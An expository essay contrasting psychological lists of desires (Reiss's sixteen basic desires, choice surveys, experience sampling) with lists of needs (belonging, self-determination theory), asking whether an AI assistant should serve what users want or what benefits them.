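# Lists of what people desire and lists of what benefits them: which should an AI assistant serve?

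## Wanting something and benefiting from it

Psychologists have drawn up lists of human motives since at least the 1930s, and the lists come in two kinds. A desire catalogue records what people want for its own sake. Steven Reiss's catalogue has sixteen basic desires, including curiosity, companionship, social standing and vengeance. A need list records what makes people do well when they have it and harms them when they lack it. Self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's theory of motivation, lists three needs: autonomy (acting willingly rather than under pressure), competence (being effective at what one does) and relatedness (closeness to other people).

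The two kinds of list overlap, since people often want what is good for them. But they also differ, and the differences have begun to matter outside psychology. Many people now take their questions, plans and troubles to AI assistants, programs that hold a conversation and carry out requests. Developers of these programs have to decide what serving a user means, and their answer may depend on whether they start from what people desire or what they need.

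### Desires and the two uses of "need"

A desire is a state of mind that inclines a person to get something or bring something about. Most of what people want on an ordinary day is a means to something else. Money is an example. In the textbook chapter *Human well-being*, Van Cleave imagines a society that provides for everyone without money, where having some would make nobody's life better. A desire catalogue lists only ends, the things people want for their own sake.

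"Need" is more ambiguous, because people also use it for things they want. Children say they need a toy for their birthday, teenagers a newer phone and parents a holiday. Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020), in *Basic psychological need theory*, treat these everyday uses as expressions of desire, which vary widely from person to person. Many strong desires are not basic psychological needs in self-determination theory, where the term means an experience that is essential to wellbeing and whose frustration raises the risk that a person will do badly.

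Philosophers make a similar distinction. Colton's *To Have a Need* (2023) separates goal needs from welfare needs. A goal need is for something that would promote an aim the person happens to have, like a match for somebody who wants to light a cigarette. A welfare need is for something that would promote a certain minimum quality of life, like a toothbrush or a friend. The need to make breakfast can be both. But Colton notes that many of our goals are bad for us, and that we need many things we have never thought about. Philosophers disagree about how high to set the minimum. Some set it at a barely decent life and others at flourishing. Colton interprets ordinary speech as setting it at a life that is going well, which is better than one that is merely "okay".

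The philosopher David Wiggins thought the word "need" has two meanings. Brandon, in *The Philosophy of Need*, explains his view with a shopper called Mary, who needs $200 to buy a dress but does not need the dress, and so does not need $200 full stop. Brandon himself thinks the word has one meaning, in which a person always needs a thing *for* something. When the speaker leaves the purpose out, listeners fill in survival or the avoidance of harm, because those are the only purposes they can assume everyone has. It hardly matters here who is right, because on either view a claim about need depends on a purpose, and whoever writes a need list has already chosen doing well as that purpose.

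People have a reason to call a desire a need. As Harry Frankfurt observed in *Necessity and desire* (1988), claims of need arouse a stronger sense of obligation than claims of desire. He also warned against exaggerating this difference, since it often makes sense to give up something one needs for something one merely wants.

Psychologists, like everyone else, have used "need" both for what people want and for what benefits them. In 1938 Henry Murray published a list of twenty "needs", defining a need broadly enough to include any force in the brain that moves a person to change an unsatisfying situation. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, object that "motive", "desire" or "goal" could replace the word without any loss of meaning. Murray's entries included dominance, acquisitiveness and self-abasement, so his list of "needs" is a list of desires. Psychologists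 still use the word in both senses, which Prentice, Halusic and Sheldon (2014) label in their title, *Integrating Theories of Psychological Needs-as-Requirements and Psychological Needs-as-Motives*.

The two usages also imply different things about how people vary. *Implicit motives and basic psychological needs* (Schüler, Baumann and colleagues, 2019) describes a careerist who sees herself as an independent loner and attaches no importance to other people's company. A psychologist in Murray's tradition would call her need for affiliation weak. In self-determination theory, she has a weak *wish* for relatedness but requires it as much as anyone does. This variation is usually called need strength, a slightly unfortunate term because it refers to how much a person values or desires the satisfaction of a need.

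### What would get an item struck off

The two lists differ in what counts as a mistake. Something doesn't belong on a list of desires if nobody seeks it for its own sake. If everyone who chases money wants it only for comfort, safety or prestige, then money doesn't belong there. Vengeance does, whatever misery it brings, as long as people want it for its own sake. Something doesn't belong on a list of needs if nobody is worse off without it, however many people crave it.

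Deci and Ryan compare their test to the way we can tell that plants need water, since plants flourish with it and wither without it. They reject most of Murray's entries by this test, because countless people reach psychological health without much power or many possessions. They make a much bolder claim for their own three needs, that nobody develops healthily while any one of them is neglected, whether or not the person consciously values it. Because this claim covers everyone, one hermit who thrived without any closeness to others would count against it, just as one person wholly without curiosity would count against Reiss's claim that everyone has all sixteen desires to some degree.

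So evidence about one kind of list can have no bearing on the other. If most people in a survey said they had no interest in friendship, that would challenge a list of desires that included it. The survey alone would not challenge a list of needs that included friendship, because the evidence for that has to come from how people fare with and without friends.

### Four classes of things

If being wanted and being beneficial are different properties, a thing can have both, either one or neither.

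| | Beneficial | Not beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted** | a good friend; breakfast | a new phone when the old one works; a cigarette |
| **Not wanted** | zinc, for a child who has never heard of it; a full meal, for someone with anorexia | an expired bus ticket |

Several of these examples come from the philosopher Smith (2009), who was answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers. He wrote that he might badly want an iPhone, but nothing in his life would go wrong without one. The cigarette is also wanted without being beneficial, but it does harm, whereas the phone may simply do no good. Vansteenkiste and colleagues make the more general point that purchases do not necessarily raise wellbeing, even when the buyer wanted them very much.

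People fail to want what would benefit them for several reasons. A child may not want zinc because he has never heard of it. A person with anorexia may know that she needs to eat and still not want to. A careerist may know about friendship but reject it because it doesn't fit her picture of herself. Others don't want to take precautions because they find them a nuisance. Colton counts seat belts and vaccinations as things we need, even though with luck we might come to no harm without them.

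Some things, such as friends, belong on both kinds of list. Psychologists' lists of either kind use general entries, so they wouldn't include phones or zinc. Someone who wants a phone may be after status or contact with friends, and those could be entries. The serious disputes are over entries like status and vengeance, which people seek but may not benefit from, and over cases like the careerist's, where the theory prescribes something the person doesn't seek.

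There is some reason to expect that many things are both wanted and beneficial. In *The need to belong* (1995), Baumeister and Leary reviewed evidence that people form attachments readily and resist breaking them, and that those who lack attachments suffer in health and adjustment. Companionship is therefore both wanted and beneficial. In *Psychological needs as basic motives, not just experiential requirements* (2009), Sheldon and Gunz reported three studies in which people who felt short of autonomy, competence or relatedness came to desire whichever they lacked. If unmet needs regularly produce matching desires, then a list of what people desire and a list of what benefits them will share some entries. This is only a tendency, as the careerist illustrates.

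### What "beneficial" means

The table depends on someone being able to tell what is beneficial. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes *for that person*, and what it consists of is an old and unsettled question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates it from other kinds of value. Giving to charity may be morally good and good for the recipients, but that leaves open whether it is good for the giver. Health is only part of wellbeing.

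Philosophers usually sort the theories into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). (Not everyone likes the arrangement: *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls it the standard one and then argues against it.)

According to hedonism, wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so a friend is good for someone only because of the enjoyment that friendship brings.

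According to desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. A desire is fulfilled when the person actually gets what they wanted, regardless of how they feel. Someone who wants to write a great novel and wrongly believes she has written one still has an unfulfilled desire.

According to objective-list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not the person desires them. Knowledge and friendship are common candidates. Theorists disagree about why an item belongs on the list. Some say it perfects human nature, some say it meets a basic need, and others say no further explanation is required.

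A need list and an objective list are different sorts of claim, though they look much alike. Deci and Ryan say that people do better with relatedness than without it. A hedonist could agree, taking relatedness to be a dependable source of pleasure. The meaning of such a claim depends largely on what the researcher counts as doing better. Psychologists of happiness mostly rely on people's own reports of how contented they are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many of them may be assuming some form of hedonism without having worked it out.

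The simplest form of desire-satisfaction theory has the more awkward consequence that a perfect catalogue of desires, listing every end people seek for its own sake and how much each person cares about it, would also be a complete account of what benefits them. Something a person wants could fail to benefit her only by getting in the way of a stronger desire. Van Cleave's example is chocolate cake for a person who is allergic to chocolate and would much rather not have the reaction. The only beneficial things people didn't want would be means to things they did. Zinc would be good for the child because she wants to run about and not feel ill. The careerist would lose nothing by having no friends, unless loneliness spoiled something else she cared about. A need list would still be useful, but only as a guide to getting what one wants.

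Hedonism and objective-list theories both allow that people can want things that don't benefit them and benefit from things they don't want. A hedonist can point to desires whose fulfilment gives no pleasure, and an objective-list theorist to goods that a particular person never wanted. The contrast between the two kinds of list therefore depends partly on which theory of wellbeing one accepts. It also depends on the lists themselves, which are short sets of general headings based largely on what people report about themselves, and those reports can be wrong. Some desire theorists also give weight only to what a person would want if fully informed. A considered desire, one that a person has or would have on informed reflection, can differ greatly from what the same person would tick on a questionnaire.

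Researchers who test whether satisfying people's desires makes them better off have to measure "better off" by something other than satisfied desire, such as mood, health or contentment with life. Someone who holds the simplest desire-satisfaction theory will say that they are measuring the wrong thing.

### Why an assistant forces the choice

A psychologist can use both kinds of list without choosing between them, and a friend giving advice can go by what you want on some days and what seems good for you on others. Developers of an AI assistant have less freedom, because they must repeatedly tell better replies from worse ones and need a measure to do it.

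Suppose the careerist asks an assistant to clear every evening until spring so she can work. The assistant should do so if the measure is whether she gets what she wants. But if the measure is how she fares, and self-determination theory is right about relatedness, a calendar with no room for other people serves her badly, even if she is delighted with it. This does not mean the assistant should overrule her. A theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and a person can believe that certain things are good for people regardless of their wishes while strictly opposing any interference with how they live. But anyone judging the assistant's work still has to decide whether the cleared calendar is better than one that leaves room for other people.

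Economists faced a version of this problem long before AI assistants existed. Pleasure and pain are hard to measure, so economists came to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences, which people reveal through choices that can be ranked and even priced. The makers of assistants can likewise easily see what users ask for, which of two answers they prefer and whether they come back the next day, but they will seldom know how those users are doing a year later. If the makers never decide what counts as having served someone, they will by default measure it by whatever signal is easiest to collect.

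## How lists of desires are made

A list of desires can be based on what people say matters to them, what they choose when they can't have everything, or what they notice themselves wanting during the day. Steven Reiss relied almost entirely on what people say. Other researchers have used choices and passing urges, and their lists look rather different from his.

Before Reiss, Henry Murray published a list of "needs" in 1938 that was in practice a list of desires. Murray thought these motives largely operate outside awareness, so he could not simply ask people about them. He and Christiana Morgan devised the Thematic Apperception Test, in which a person tells a story about each of several pictures of ambiguous scenes, and a psychologist infers the person's motives from the stories. Reiss and Havercamp (1998), in *Toward a Comprehensive Assessment of Fundamental Motivation*, took ideas from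 Murray's list but wanted a questionnaire instead of the picture test, because they thought the test's validity was unsettled.

### Deciding what to ask about

Reiss, a professor at Ohio State University, and Susan Havercamp, a graduate student there, began by separating ends from means. In one of their examples, a person takes a second job for the income, wants the income to pay for health care, and wants the health care so that the family survives. The job, the income and the health care are all means. Only the family's survival could go on the list, because the person has no further reason for wanting it.

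Reiss and Havercamp drew a list of 25 motives from Murray's theory, studies of motivation, books on mental illness and the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. They included a motive only if people sought it for its own sake, everyone had it, and it accounted for a good deal of psychologically significant behaviour.

Reiss and Havercamp then crossed out thirst, concluding that it explains little everyday behaviour. Everyone gets thirsty, and people drink to relieve thirst for its own sake, but apart from those with polydipsia (excessive drinking), people differ little in what thirst leads them to do. Hunger stayed on the list because many cultures have rules about preparing and eating food, and unusual appetites play a part in eating disorders.

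Reiss and Havercamp crossed water off their list of desires, though any list of what benefits people would have to include it. None of their three conditions concerns whether people are better off for getting what they want. Vengeance and social prestige met the conditions, so both are on the list.

Reiss and Havercamp remarked that nearly all the motives on their final list have been thought to have survival value, but they did not use survival value to decide which motives to include. A motive can also help a species survive without making anyone's life go well. For example, a quick temper may have kept rivals away from food while making whoever had it miserable.

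Reiss wrote between 8 and 18 statements for each of the 24 remaining motives. For two months, colleagues, relatives and friends read them and suggested more. Reiss later reported that there were nearly 500 candidate statements. He and Havercamp cut these to 328 by removing duplicates. They left out any statement that described something as a means to something else, such as "Sex is a great way to get to know somebody."

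Some statements in Reiss's questionnaire are about importance, such as "Sex is very important to me", but many are about enjoyment, such as "I love parties". A person can enjoy parties without ever going out of her way to attend one. The questionnaire score adds the two sorts of answer together, although Reiss usually described the answers as ratings of importance.

### How factor analysis works

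Reiss and Havercamp reduced hundreds of statements to a short list using factor analysis, a statistical method for working out whether many different answers reflect a few underlying differences between people.

Suppose a few hundred people say how far they agree with three statements about food and three about company. Those who agree strongly with one food statement tend to agree with the other two. The correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, is 0.56 between the first and second food statements, 0.48 between the first and third, and 0.42 between the second and third. Answers about food barely correlate with answers about company.

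The researcher now supposes that the three food answers all reflect one thing that nobody has measured directly, which we might call appetite. How closely each statement reflects it is the statement's *loading*. If appetite is all that the three statements have in common, the correlation between any two of them equals their loadings multiplied together. Writing *a*, *b* and *c* for the loadings:

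*a* × *b* = 0.56  
*a* × *c* = 0.48  
*b* × *c* = 0.42

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third gives *a*² = 0.64, so *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.6. The company statements have loadings near zero on appetite and form their own factor. With hundreds of statements, no solution fits exactly, so a computer searches for the loadings that come closest, but the reasoning is the same. The researcher then reads the statements in each group and names the group.

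A desire could appear on Reiss's list only if somebody had written statements about it and people responded to those statements differently. If everybody wanted something to exactly the same degree, the answers about it would not vary and factor analysis would find no factor. Reiss and Havercamp ran into a mild form of this problem when too many people agreed with "My personal honor is very important to me". They reworded the statement to say that honour is "foremost in guiding my behavior", which fewer people would strongly endorse.

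So factor analysis can't show that everyone has a given desire, although this was one of the three conditions. To support that condition, Reiss and Havercamp pointed instead to similar motives in animals and to the older theories of human instinct by William James and William McDougall.

### From 328 statements to sixteen desires

A first group of 401 adolescents and adults filled in the questionnaire. Reiss and Havercamp expected 24 factors, one for each motive they had started with, but a standard graphical check suggested 12. They tried every number from 10 to 20 and chose 15 because that result was the easiest to interpret.

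Several of the motives the researchers had expected did not appear as separate factors. Statements about mastery grouped with curiosity, statements about romantic love with sex, and the wish for attention with power and money. Helping others, positive self-regard and self-control produced no factor. Self-regard dropped out because of how people's answers correlated, whereas someone compiling a list of needs would have wanted to know what happens to people who lack it, and might have argued for keeping it.

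Reiss and Havercamp then wrote 110 new statements, reworded some old ones and tried again with 380 new people. This time 17 factors were the easiest to interpret, including one for family where they might have expected a general desire to nurture. In a third round, with 341 people, they returned to 15 factors, having merged anxiety with pain and dropped frustration. These 15 factors accounted for 53% of the variation in people's answers. The participants in these rounds were more varied than the students who take part in most psychology studies, and included legal secretaries, military reservists, nursing-home residents and the staff of a McDonald's.

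In the fourth round they stopped looking for new factors and tested whether the same 15 would fit the answers of 398 new people. The fit was close, at 0.047 on a standard index of misfit where 0 is perfect. But 118 of the 121 statements were the same as before, so the result is good evidence that people's answers to these statements fall into these groups, but not evidence about whether other statements would have produced other groups.

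Reiss and Havercamp give their total as 2,548 people (a 2004 paper by Reiss has 2,554), of whom 1,520 rated their own desires in the four rounds just described. Another 953 were people with intellectual disabilities, whom relatives, carers and other staff rated on a separate questionnaire. The remaining 75 took part in a study of whether scores stay the same over time.

Reiss later added saving as a sixteenth desire and tested the longer list on 512 adults. He also renamed several others. The descriptions below of the original fifteen follow Ohio State University's *Fundamental Goals and Values Identified* (1998), a press release about the study.

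| Name in 1998 | Later name | What the person desires |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Curiosity | to learn |
| Food | Eating | to eat |
| Honor | Honor | to live by a code of conduct |
| Rejection | Acceptance | to avoid social rejection |
| Sex | Romance | sexual behaviour and fantasies |
| Physical exercise | Physical activity | to move and use the body |
| Order | Order | a certain amount of organisation in daily life |
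| Independence | Independence | to make one's own decisions |
| Vengeance | Vengeance | to retaliate when offended |
| Social contact | Social contact | the company of others |
| Family | Family | time with one's own family |
| Social prestige | Status | prestige and positive attention |
| Aversive sensations | Tranquility | to avoid pain and anxiety |
| Citizenship | Idealism | public service and social justice |
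| Power | Power | to influence people |
| (absent) | Saving | to collect things and be frugal |

Independence sounds like autonomy in self-determination theory, though Reiss disagrees with Deci and Ryan about whether they are the same thing. In *The Sixteen Basic Desires*, Reiss (2012) also calls all sixteen desires "psychological needs", using "need" as Murray did. He believes that people rank them differently and that a person's ranking shows what they value.

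### Do the scores mean anything?

Reiss's questionnaire gives consistent results, which is a minimum requirement for a questionnaire of this kind. Each desire has eight statements, and their internal consistency ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 across the desires, where 1 is perfect agreement. When 31 undergraduates filled in the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.80 or more for every desire. The group was small and two weeks is a short interval for testing a theory about lasting differences between people, but the figures are high.

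It is harder to tell whether the scores predict behaviour. Reiss and Havercamp ran three further studies involving 764 adults in ten samples, along with 737 others for comparison, and reported that people's scores correlated with their real-world behaviour. By 2012 Reiss was claiming that he could predict someone's behaviour "with significant validity" from how they rank the sixteen desires.

Questionnaire scores should correlate at least somewhat with behavior, since people who spend their weekends running are likely to agree that they love exercise. But people partly work out what they want by looking at what they do, so the correlation could arise even if the questionnaire measured only habits. Scores that predicted what people went on to do in a situation new to them would be better evidence that the questionnaire measures desires.

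### Wanting a certain amount

Reiss held that each of us has a preferred amount of each thing and acts to return to it after getting too much or too little. Someone who likes company three evenings a week will look for people after a quiet month and for solitude after a week of dinners. A high score on his questionnaire therefore does not mean that the person wants as much as possible. The press release describes order as the *amount* of organisation a person desires, which fits this idea well.

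A weak desire is also a preference. Someone who scores low on curiosity would rather not have a long lecture, and someone who scores low on vengeance would rather let an insult go. So knowing that everyone desires status doesn't tell us whether a given person would welcome more of it, because she may already have as much as she wants, or too much.

### Reiss's bridge from desire to benefit

Reiss did not require a desire to be beneficial to include it on his list, but he believed that satisfying the sixteen desires is good for people. He distinguished feel-good happiness, which is pleasure and wears off quickly, from value-based happiness, a more lasting sense that one's life has meaning. He argued that people get value-based happiness by satisfying the basic desires that matter most to them, so they should find out which ones those are and look for work, relationships and pastimes that fit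 those desires.

On this view, what benefits a person depends on the person. Reiss would tell the careerist with no interest in other people's company to find a job that satisfies her ambition. He would not expect her to lose much by having few friends, but Deci and Ryan would.

Reiss's claim can be read in two ways. If value-based happiness is defined as the experience of satisfying one's strongest desires, a vengeful person who gets even automatically has it, and no evidence could count against the claim. If it is a sense of meaning that we can measure separately, the claim might be false, and we would have to check whether vengeful people who get even find their lives more meaningful than those who don't. The questionnaire can't show whether they do, because it doesn't measure how anyone's life is going.

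Reiss and Havercamp's remarks on mental illness make it difficult to treat people's desires as a reliable guide to what is good for them. They print, only as an illustration, the profile of a person with an intellectual disability and major depression whose desire for most things is very low. If we took this profile as a guide to what would benefit that person, we would conclude that hardly anything would. Reiss and Havercamp instead describe much mental illness as a disturbance in caring, in which people care too little, too much or about unusual things, and they hope that therapists will correct it. Calling someone's caring disturbed requires a standard that does not come from what that person cares about.

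### Having people choose

People can agree that everything on a questionnaire is important, because agreeing doesn't require them to give anything up. Economists prefer to make them trade one thing for another. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) did this on a very large scale in *What Do People Want?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. They started with more than 2,000 "aspects" of life and report results for 126, including sleep, financial security and the happiness of one's family. Like Reiss, they tried to list ends rather than means.

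Each respondent first rated their own level of an aspect over the past year, from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes to two aspects. For example, a respondent might choose between raising the happiness of her family from 58 to 60 and raising the extent to which others honour her culture and traditions from 40 to 46. If she picks her family's happiness, two points of it are worth more to her than six points of the other aspect, so one point is worth at least three times as much. Benjamin and colleagues assume that, with some error, people pick the option with the higher total value, which is the number of points multiplied by the value of each point. From many such choices they can estimate how much people value a point of each aspect compared with a point of the average aspect.

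In the study, 3,358 Americans who do paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website made over a million choices. The main estimates use 574,282 choices by the 896 people who answered for all 126 aspects. Family, financial security and health ranked highest, typically valued at 5 to 20 times the average. Parents valued a point of their children's health at about 67 times the average, far more than anything else. Status and various public goods ranked lowest, and feeling generous ranked 107th.

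Life satisfaction, which many psychologists use to measure wellbeing, was worth only about twice the average. This is awkward for anyone who wants to measure wellbeing by what people care about most, but less so for someone who thinks the two are different. A parent who would give up much of her own contentment for a healthy child may want the child's health more than she wants her own life to go well.

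Benjamin and colleagues worried that people might have been trying to look good, so they asked respondents how far someone would play down their wish for each aspect because openly wanting it might look bad. Aspects that people would be embarrassed to want did get lower values, but this accounted for only 15% of the variation between aspects. Correcting for it left the ranking much as it was, although the wish to earn more than the people around you moved up.

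These values are for having *a little more* of something, so they depend on how much people already have. For many aspects, respondents who had less of something valued an improvement more, as Reiss's idea of a set point would lead us to expect. The low ranking of status might therefore mean that people don't care about status, or that most of them have about as much as they want.

Benjamin and colleagues also compare their result for status with self-determination theory's claim that goals such as prestige do little for wellbeing. Both may well be true, since their result is about what people want and the theory's claim is about what benefits them. In a footnote, they say they expect only small differences, in surveys like theirs, between what people value, desire and prefer and what makes their lives go well. If that assumption is right, a list of desires and a list of needs should be nearly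 the same, but the choices people make in the surveys don't test it.

### Catching desires as they occur

Both of these methods ask people about their lives in general. *Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) instead asked people what they wanted at that moment. Its data came from 205 people in and around the German city of Würzburg, about three quarters of them students, who carried BlackBerrys that went off seven times a day for a week. Each time, participants reported whether they had a desire or had had one in the last half hour. If so, they picked its category from a list of fifteen, rated its strength from 0 to 7, and reported whether it conflicted with their goals, whether they tried to resist it and whether they acted on it.

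Participants had a current desire on half of the occasions when they answered, and reported 7,827 desires in all. (*Self-control in daily life* gives similar rates for two later studies.) The most common desires were for food (28% of the total), sleep (10%) and non-alcoholic drinks (nearly 9%), followed by media use, leisure and social contact, at 7 or 8% each. Thirst, which Reiss and Havercamp had dropped because it explains so little behaviour, was therefore more common than the desire for social contact.

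Participants rarely reported wanting revenge. Eight of the 7,827 reports were of an urge to be aggressive. However, revenge was not among the categories that Hofmann and colleagues supplied, so participants had to type it in themselves. It may also be that most people in Würzburg have no cause for revenge in an ordinary week, but would want it badly if someone gave them cause.

Frequent desires were not always strong ones. Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, analysed the same data by type of desire and found that desires for sleep and sex were the strongest on average, although sex accounted for under 5% of reports. Desires for tobacco and alcohol were the weakest, which surprised the researchers given how addictive both are. Ranking desires by frequency would put tobacco just above sex, while ranking them by strength would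 put the two at opposite ends.

Participants' behaviour was no better a guide to what they wanted on the whole. When they tried to resist using media, such as checking email or social networks, they gave in 42% of the time. Anyone judging by their behaviour would have counted these as desires they were happy to satisfy.

The goals that conflicted with these desires included doing well academically, using time efficiently, eating healthily, saving money, social recognition and moral integrity. Several of these resemble entries in Reiss's catalogue (status, honor and saving) that had no category among the momentary desires. People cared about these goals during the week but didn't experience them as cravings. A wish to be an honest person, for example, rarely fits Hofmann and colleagues' definition of a desire as something in the focus of attention that promises pleasure or relief.

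### Whether the methods give the same list

They don't, as the table makes fairly clear.

| | Reiss's sixteen | Benjamin and colleagues | Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Family** | on the list | at the top | no category of its own |
| **Company** | on the list | relationships well above average | 7% of desires, fairly strong |
| **Status** | on the list | at the bottom | appears only among conflicting goals |
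| **Money** | only as saving | financial security near the top | spending, 2% of desires |
| **Health** | not on the list | near the top | appears only among conflicting goals |
| **Sleep** | not on the list | about average | 10% of desires, among the strongest |

Much of this disagreement comes from the headings that the researchers chose in advance. Health is missing from Reiss's list partly because he treated health care as a means to survival. The 126 aspects in the American survey include having enough money to pay for the health care one's family needs, which Reiss would treat as a means to a further end. Deciding what people want for its own sake takes judgement, and two careful groups of researchers decided differently.

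Reiss says that everybody desires status, and Benjamin and colleagues find that people will give up almost nothing for it. These claims are compatible, because a desire gets onto Reiss's list if people differ consistently in how much of it they have, even if nearly everyone has rather little. His factor analysis groups statements together but does not weigh one group against another, so it can't show how much a typical person cares about status compared with family. The choices are the best evidence of the three on that question.

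Rated importance and choice agree quite well when the headings are the same. Benjamin and colleagues separately asked people how important each of their 126 aspects was, and the answers correlated at 0.84 with the values they had worked out from choices. When they asked how much people would be willing to give up for each aspect, the correlation rose to 0.93. Still, the choices were hypothetical, so the survey compares what people say matters with what they say they would choose.

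Unlike ratings and choices, felt urges are mostly about the body and the next few hours, and they often conflict with what the same people consider important. Urges are evidence about what holds a person's attention at a given moment, whereas ratings and choices are closer to what the person wants on reflection. I would not conclude from these differences that urges are less genuine than ratings.

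### Criticisms of Reiss's list

The most obvious criticism is that the results depend on which statements the questionnaire includes. Reiss and Havercamp reply that they searched widely, and that their first questionnaire covered every significant end their colleagues had suggested. This helps, but the colleagues, relatives and friends of two psychologists in Ohio are a small sample of humanity. In the Ohio State press release, Reiss claimed that nearly everything important that people want comes down to one or more of fifteen desires, but he later had to add a sixteenth.

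The number of factors was also a matter of judgement. The researchers' theory pointed to 24, the graph to 12, and they chose 15 because it made the most sense to them. The same 15 factors fitted a fresh sample, but the researchers report no test of whether 12 or 17 would have fitted it just as well.

Another worry is that people may not know what they want, or may not admit to it. Reiss and Havercamp address this with ratings of 953 people by others. These ratings produced similar groups, with counterparts to 13 of the 15 factors in the self-report questionnaire. This is reasonable evidence that the list doesn't merely reflect how people like to present themselves. In the follow-up studies, scores also correlated only weakly (0.16 on average) with a standard measure of people's tendency to give flattering answers about themselves.

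However, the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Reiss wrote both sets of statements with much the same motives in mind. Power and citizenship did not appear in the ratings. Social contact did not appear at first either, but Reiss and Havercamp kept it because they thought it too significant to leave out. They may have been right, but one of the 13 matches therefore came from their own decision.

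Few people outside Reiss's circle have tested his list. In 2012 he summed up the support for it by citing peer-reviewed studies of thousands of people from different backgrounds, but both of the studies he named were by himself and Havercamp. Most of the people who rated themselves in the original research lived in the United States or Canada, which makes it weak evidence for a claim about everyone. The questionnaire is also a commercial product, the Reiss Motivation Profile, so its sellers have a reason to leave the sixteen desires as they are. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but it makes independent studies more valuable than another from the same source.

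## How a need is told apart from a want

Reiss could leave thirst off his list and keep vengeance on it without asking whether either is good for anyone. A psychologist drawing up a list of needs has to find out what happens to people who go without. Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary tried to do this in *The need to belong*, where they set nine conditions that a motive must meet to count as fundamental:

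1. It affects people in nearly all circumstances.
2. People feel better or worse depending on whether they satisfy it.
3. It influences what they notice and think about.
4. They suffer ill effects, for example in their health, when something thwarts it.
5. They act to satisfy it, ease off when they have enough, and accept substitutes.
6. Everyone has it.
7. It does not derive from another motive.
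8. It affects many kinds of behaviour.
9. It helps to explain things outside psychology, such as patterns in history or economics.

A strong and widespread desire could meet eight of these conditions without doing anyone any good. The wish for status, for example, plausibly affects people's moods, thoughts and behaviour almost everywhere. Only the condition about ill effects separates needs from wants. According to Baumeister and Leary, an unmet need leads to medical, psychological or behavioural pathology, whereas an unmet want leads at most to temporary distress.

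Something isn't a need just because people are upset when they don't get it. A man who misses a promotion may be miserable for a month, but promotion would be a need only if people who never got one fell ill or broke down more often than people who did, and if missing the promotion were the reason.

Baumeister and Leary also expect people to stop looking for more of a thing once they have enough. Reiss expected this too, but he defined "enough" as the amount a person prefers, while Baumeister and Leary define it as the minimum a person needs to avoid harm. Someone could be content with two friends when she would be healthier with four, or want ten when she needs only four.

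### Whether people need to belong

Baumeister and Leary applied their conditions to belonging. They claim that people need at least a few lasting relationships in which each person cares about the other, with frequent and mostly pleasant contact. They say the claim would be false if many people could live happy, healthy lives in isolation, but they allow occasional exceptions. Their claim is therefore more modest than Deci and Ryan's claim about relatedness, which one person thriving in isolation would contradict.

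Much of their evidence compares married people with everyone else. Bloom, White and Asher (1979) reviewed studies of admissions to mental hospitals and found the highest rates among divorced and separated people and the lowest among married people. The rate for divorced people was at least 3 times the rate for married people, and possibly as much as 22 times. But mental illness can end a marriage or prevent one, and a married person may stay out of hospital because somebody at home can look after them.

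A study of cancer patients by Goodwin and colleagues (1987) is harder to explain away. Married patients survived better than single ones even after the researchers adjusted for how early the cancer was found, how likely the patient was to receive treatment, and smoking. That rules out several practical ways a spouse might help, but not all of them.

Another worry is that unhappiness may lead people to describe their friends as unsupportive. Cutrona (1989) dealt with this in a study of pregnant teenagers by asking an adult who knew each girl well to rate how much support she had. The adults' ratings predicted how the girls fared, in some cases better than the girls' own ratings did.

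Baumeister and Leary admit that the evidence is weaker that people need both a caring relationship and frequent contact. In one study, women who had recently moved to Boston were often lonely despite strong marriages, because their husbands were out all day and they had no local friends. Frequent contact alone is not enough either. Other researchers concluded that a bad marriage may be worse for health and happiness than being alone.

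Baumeister and Leary acknowledge that several of their findings are only correlations, but say the studies that could distinguish cause from effect consistently pointed to a lack of belonging as the cause. This is decent evidence that belonging is a need, and much better evidence than people liking company.

### The three needs of self-determination theory

Self-determination theorists began with experiments on intrinsic motivation, or doing something because it is interesting in itself. Praise for doing an activity well tended to increase people's interest in it, while rewards for an activity they already found interesting could reduce their interest. The theorists inferred that people need to feel effective and to feel that they choose what they do. They added a third need, relatedness, when they studied how people come to embrace uninteresting tasks. People do this more readily when they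 feel connected to whoever is encouraging them.

Vansteenkiste and colleagues define each need by what it is like to have it met and to have it frustrated:

- **Autonomy** is the experience of acting willingly, in ways one endorses. A person whose autonomy is frustrated feels pressured, or pushed in a direction she doesn't want to go.
- **Competence** is the experience of being effective and mastering things. Its frustration brings a sense of failure or helplessness.
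- **Relatedness** is the experience of warmth, closeness and mattering to other people. Its frustration brings loneliness and a sense of exclusion.

Frustrating a need is worse than leaving it unmet. A newcomer lacks relatedness at work if her colleagues haven't yet got to know her, but her need for it is frustrated if they shut her out. In studies of athletes, Bartholomew and colleagues (2011) found that need frustration predicted burnout and symptoms of disordered eating better than low satisfaction alone did. The careerist who has no interest in friends may lack closeness without anyone having rejected her, in which case the theory gives less reason to expect serious harm.

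Self-determination theorists have their own nine criteria for what counts as a need. Vansteenkiste and colleagues call five of them basic and treat the other four as following from those five.

| Criterion | What a need must be like |
|---|---|
| **Psychological** (basic) | It concerns the mind rather than the body |
| **Essential** (basic) | Satisfying it helps people to do well, and frustrating it leads to problems such as mental illness |
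| **Inherent** (basic) | It is part of evolved human nature |
| **Distinct** (basic) | It has its own kind of experience and does not arise only from the frustration of another need |
| **Universal** (basic) | It matters for everyone, whatever their age, culture, personality or need strength |
| **Pervasive** | Its effects appear in thought, feeling and behaviour, and in the body |
| **Content-specific** | People can recognise it in particular experiences and describe them |
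| **Directional** | It sometimes leads people to look for satisfaction, or to react when something thwarts it |
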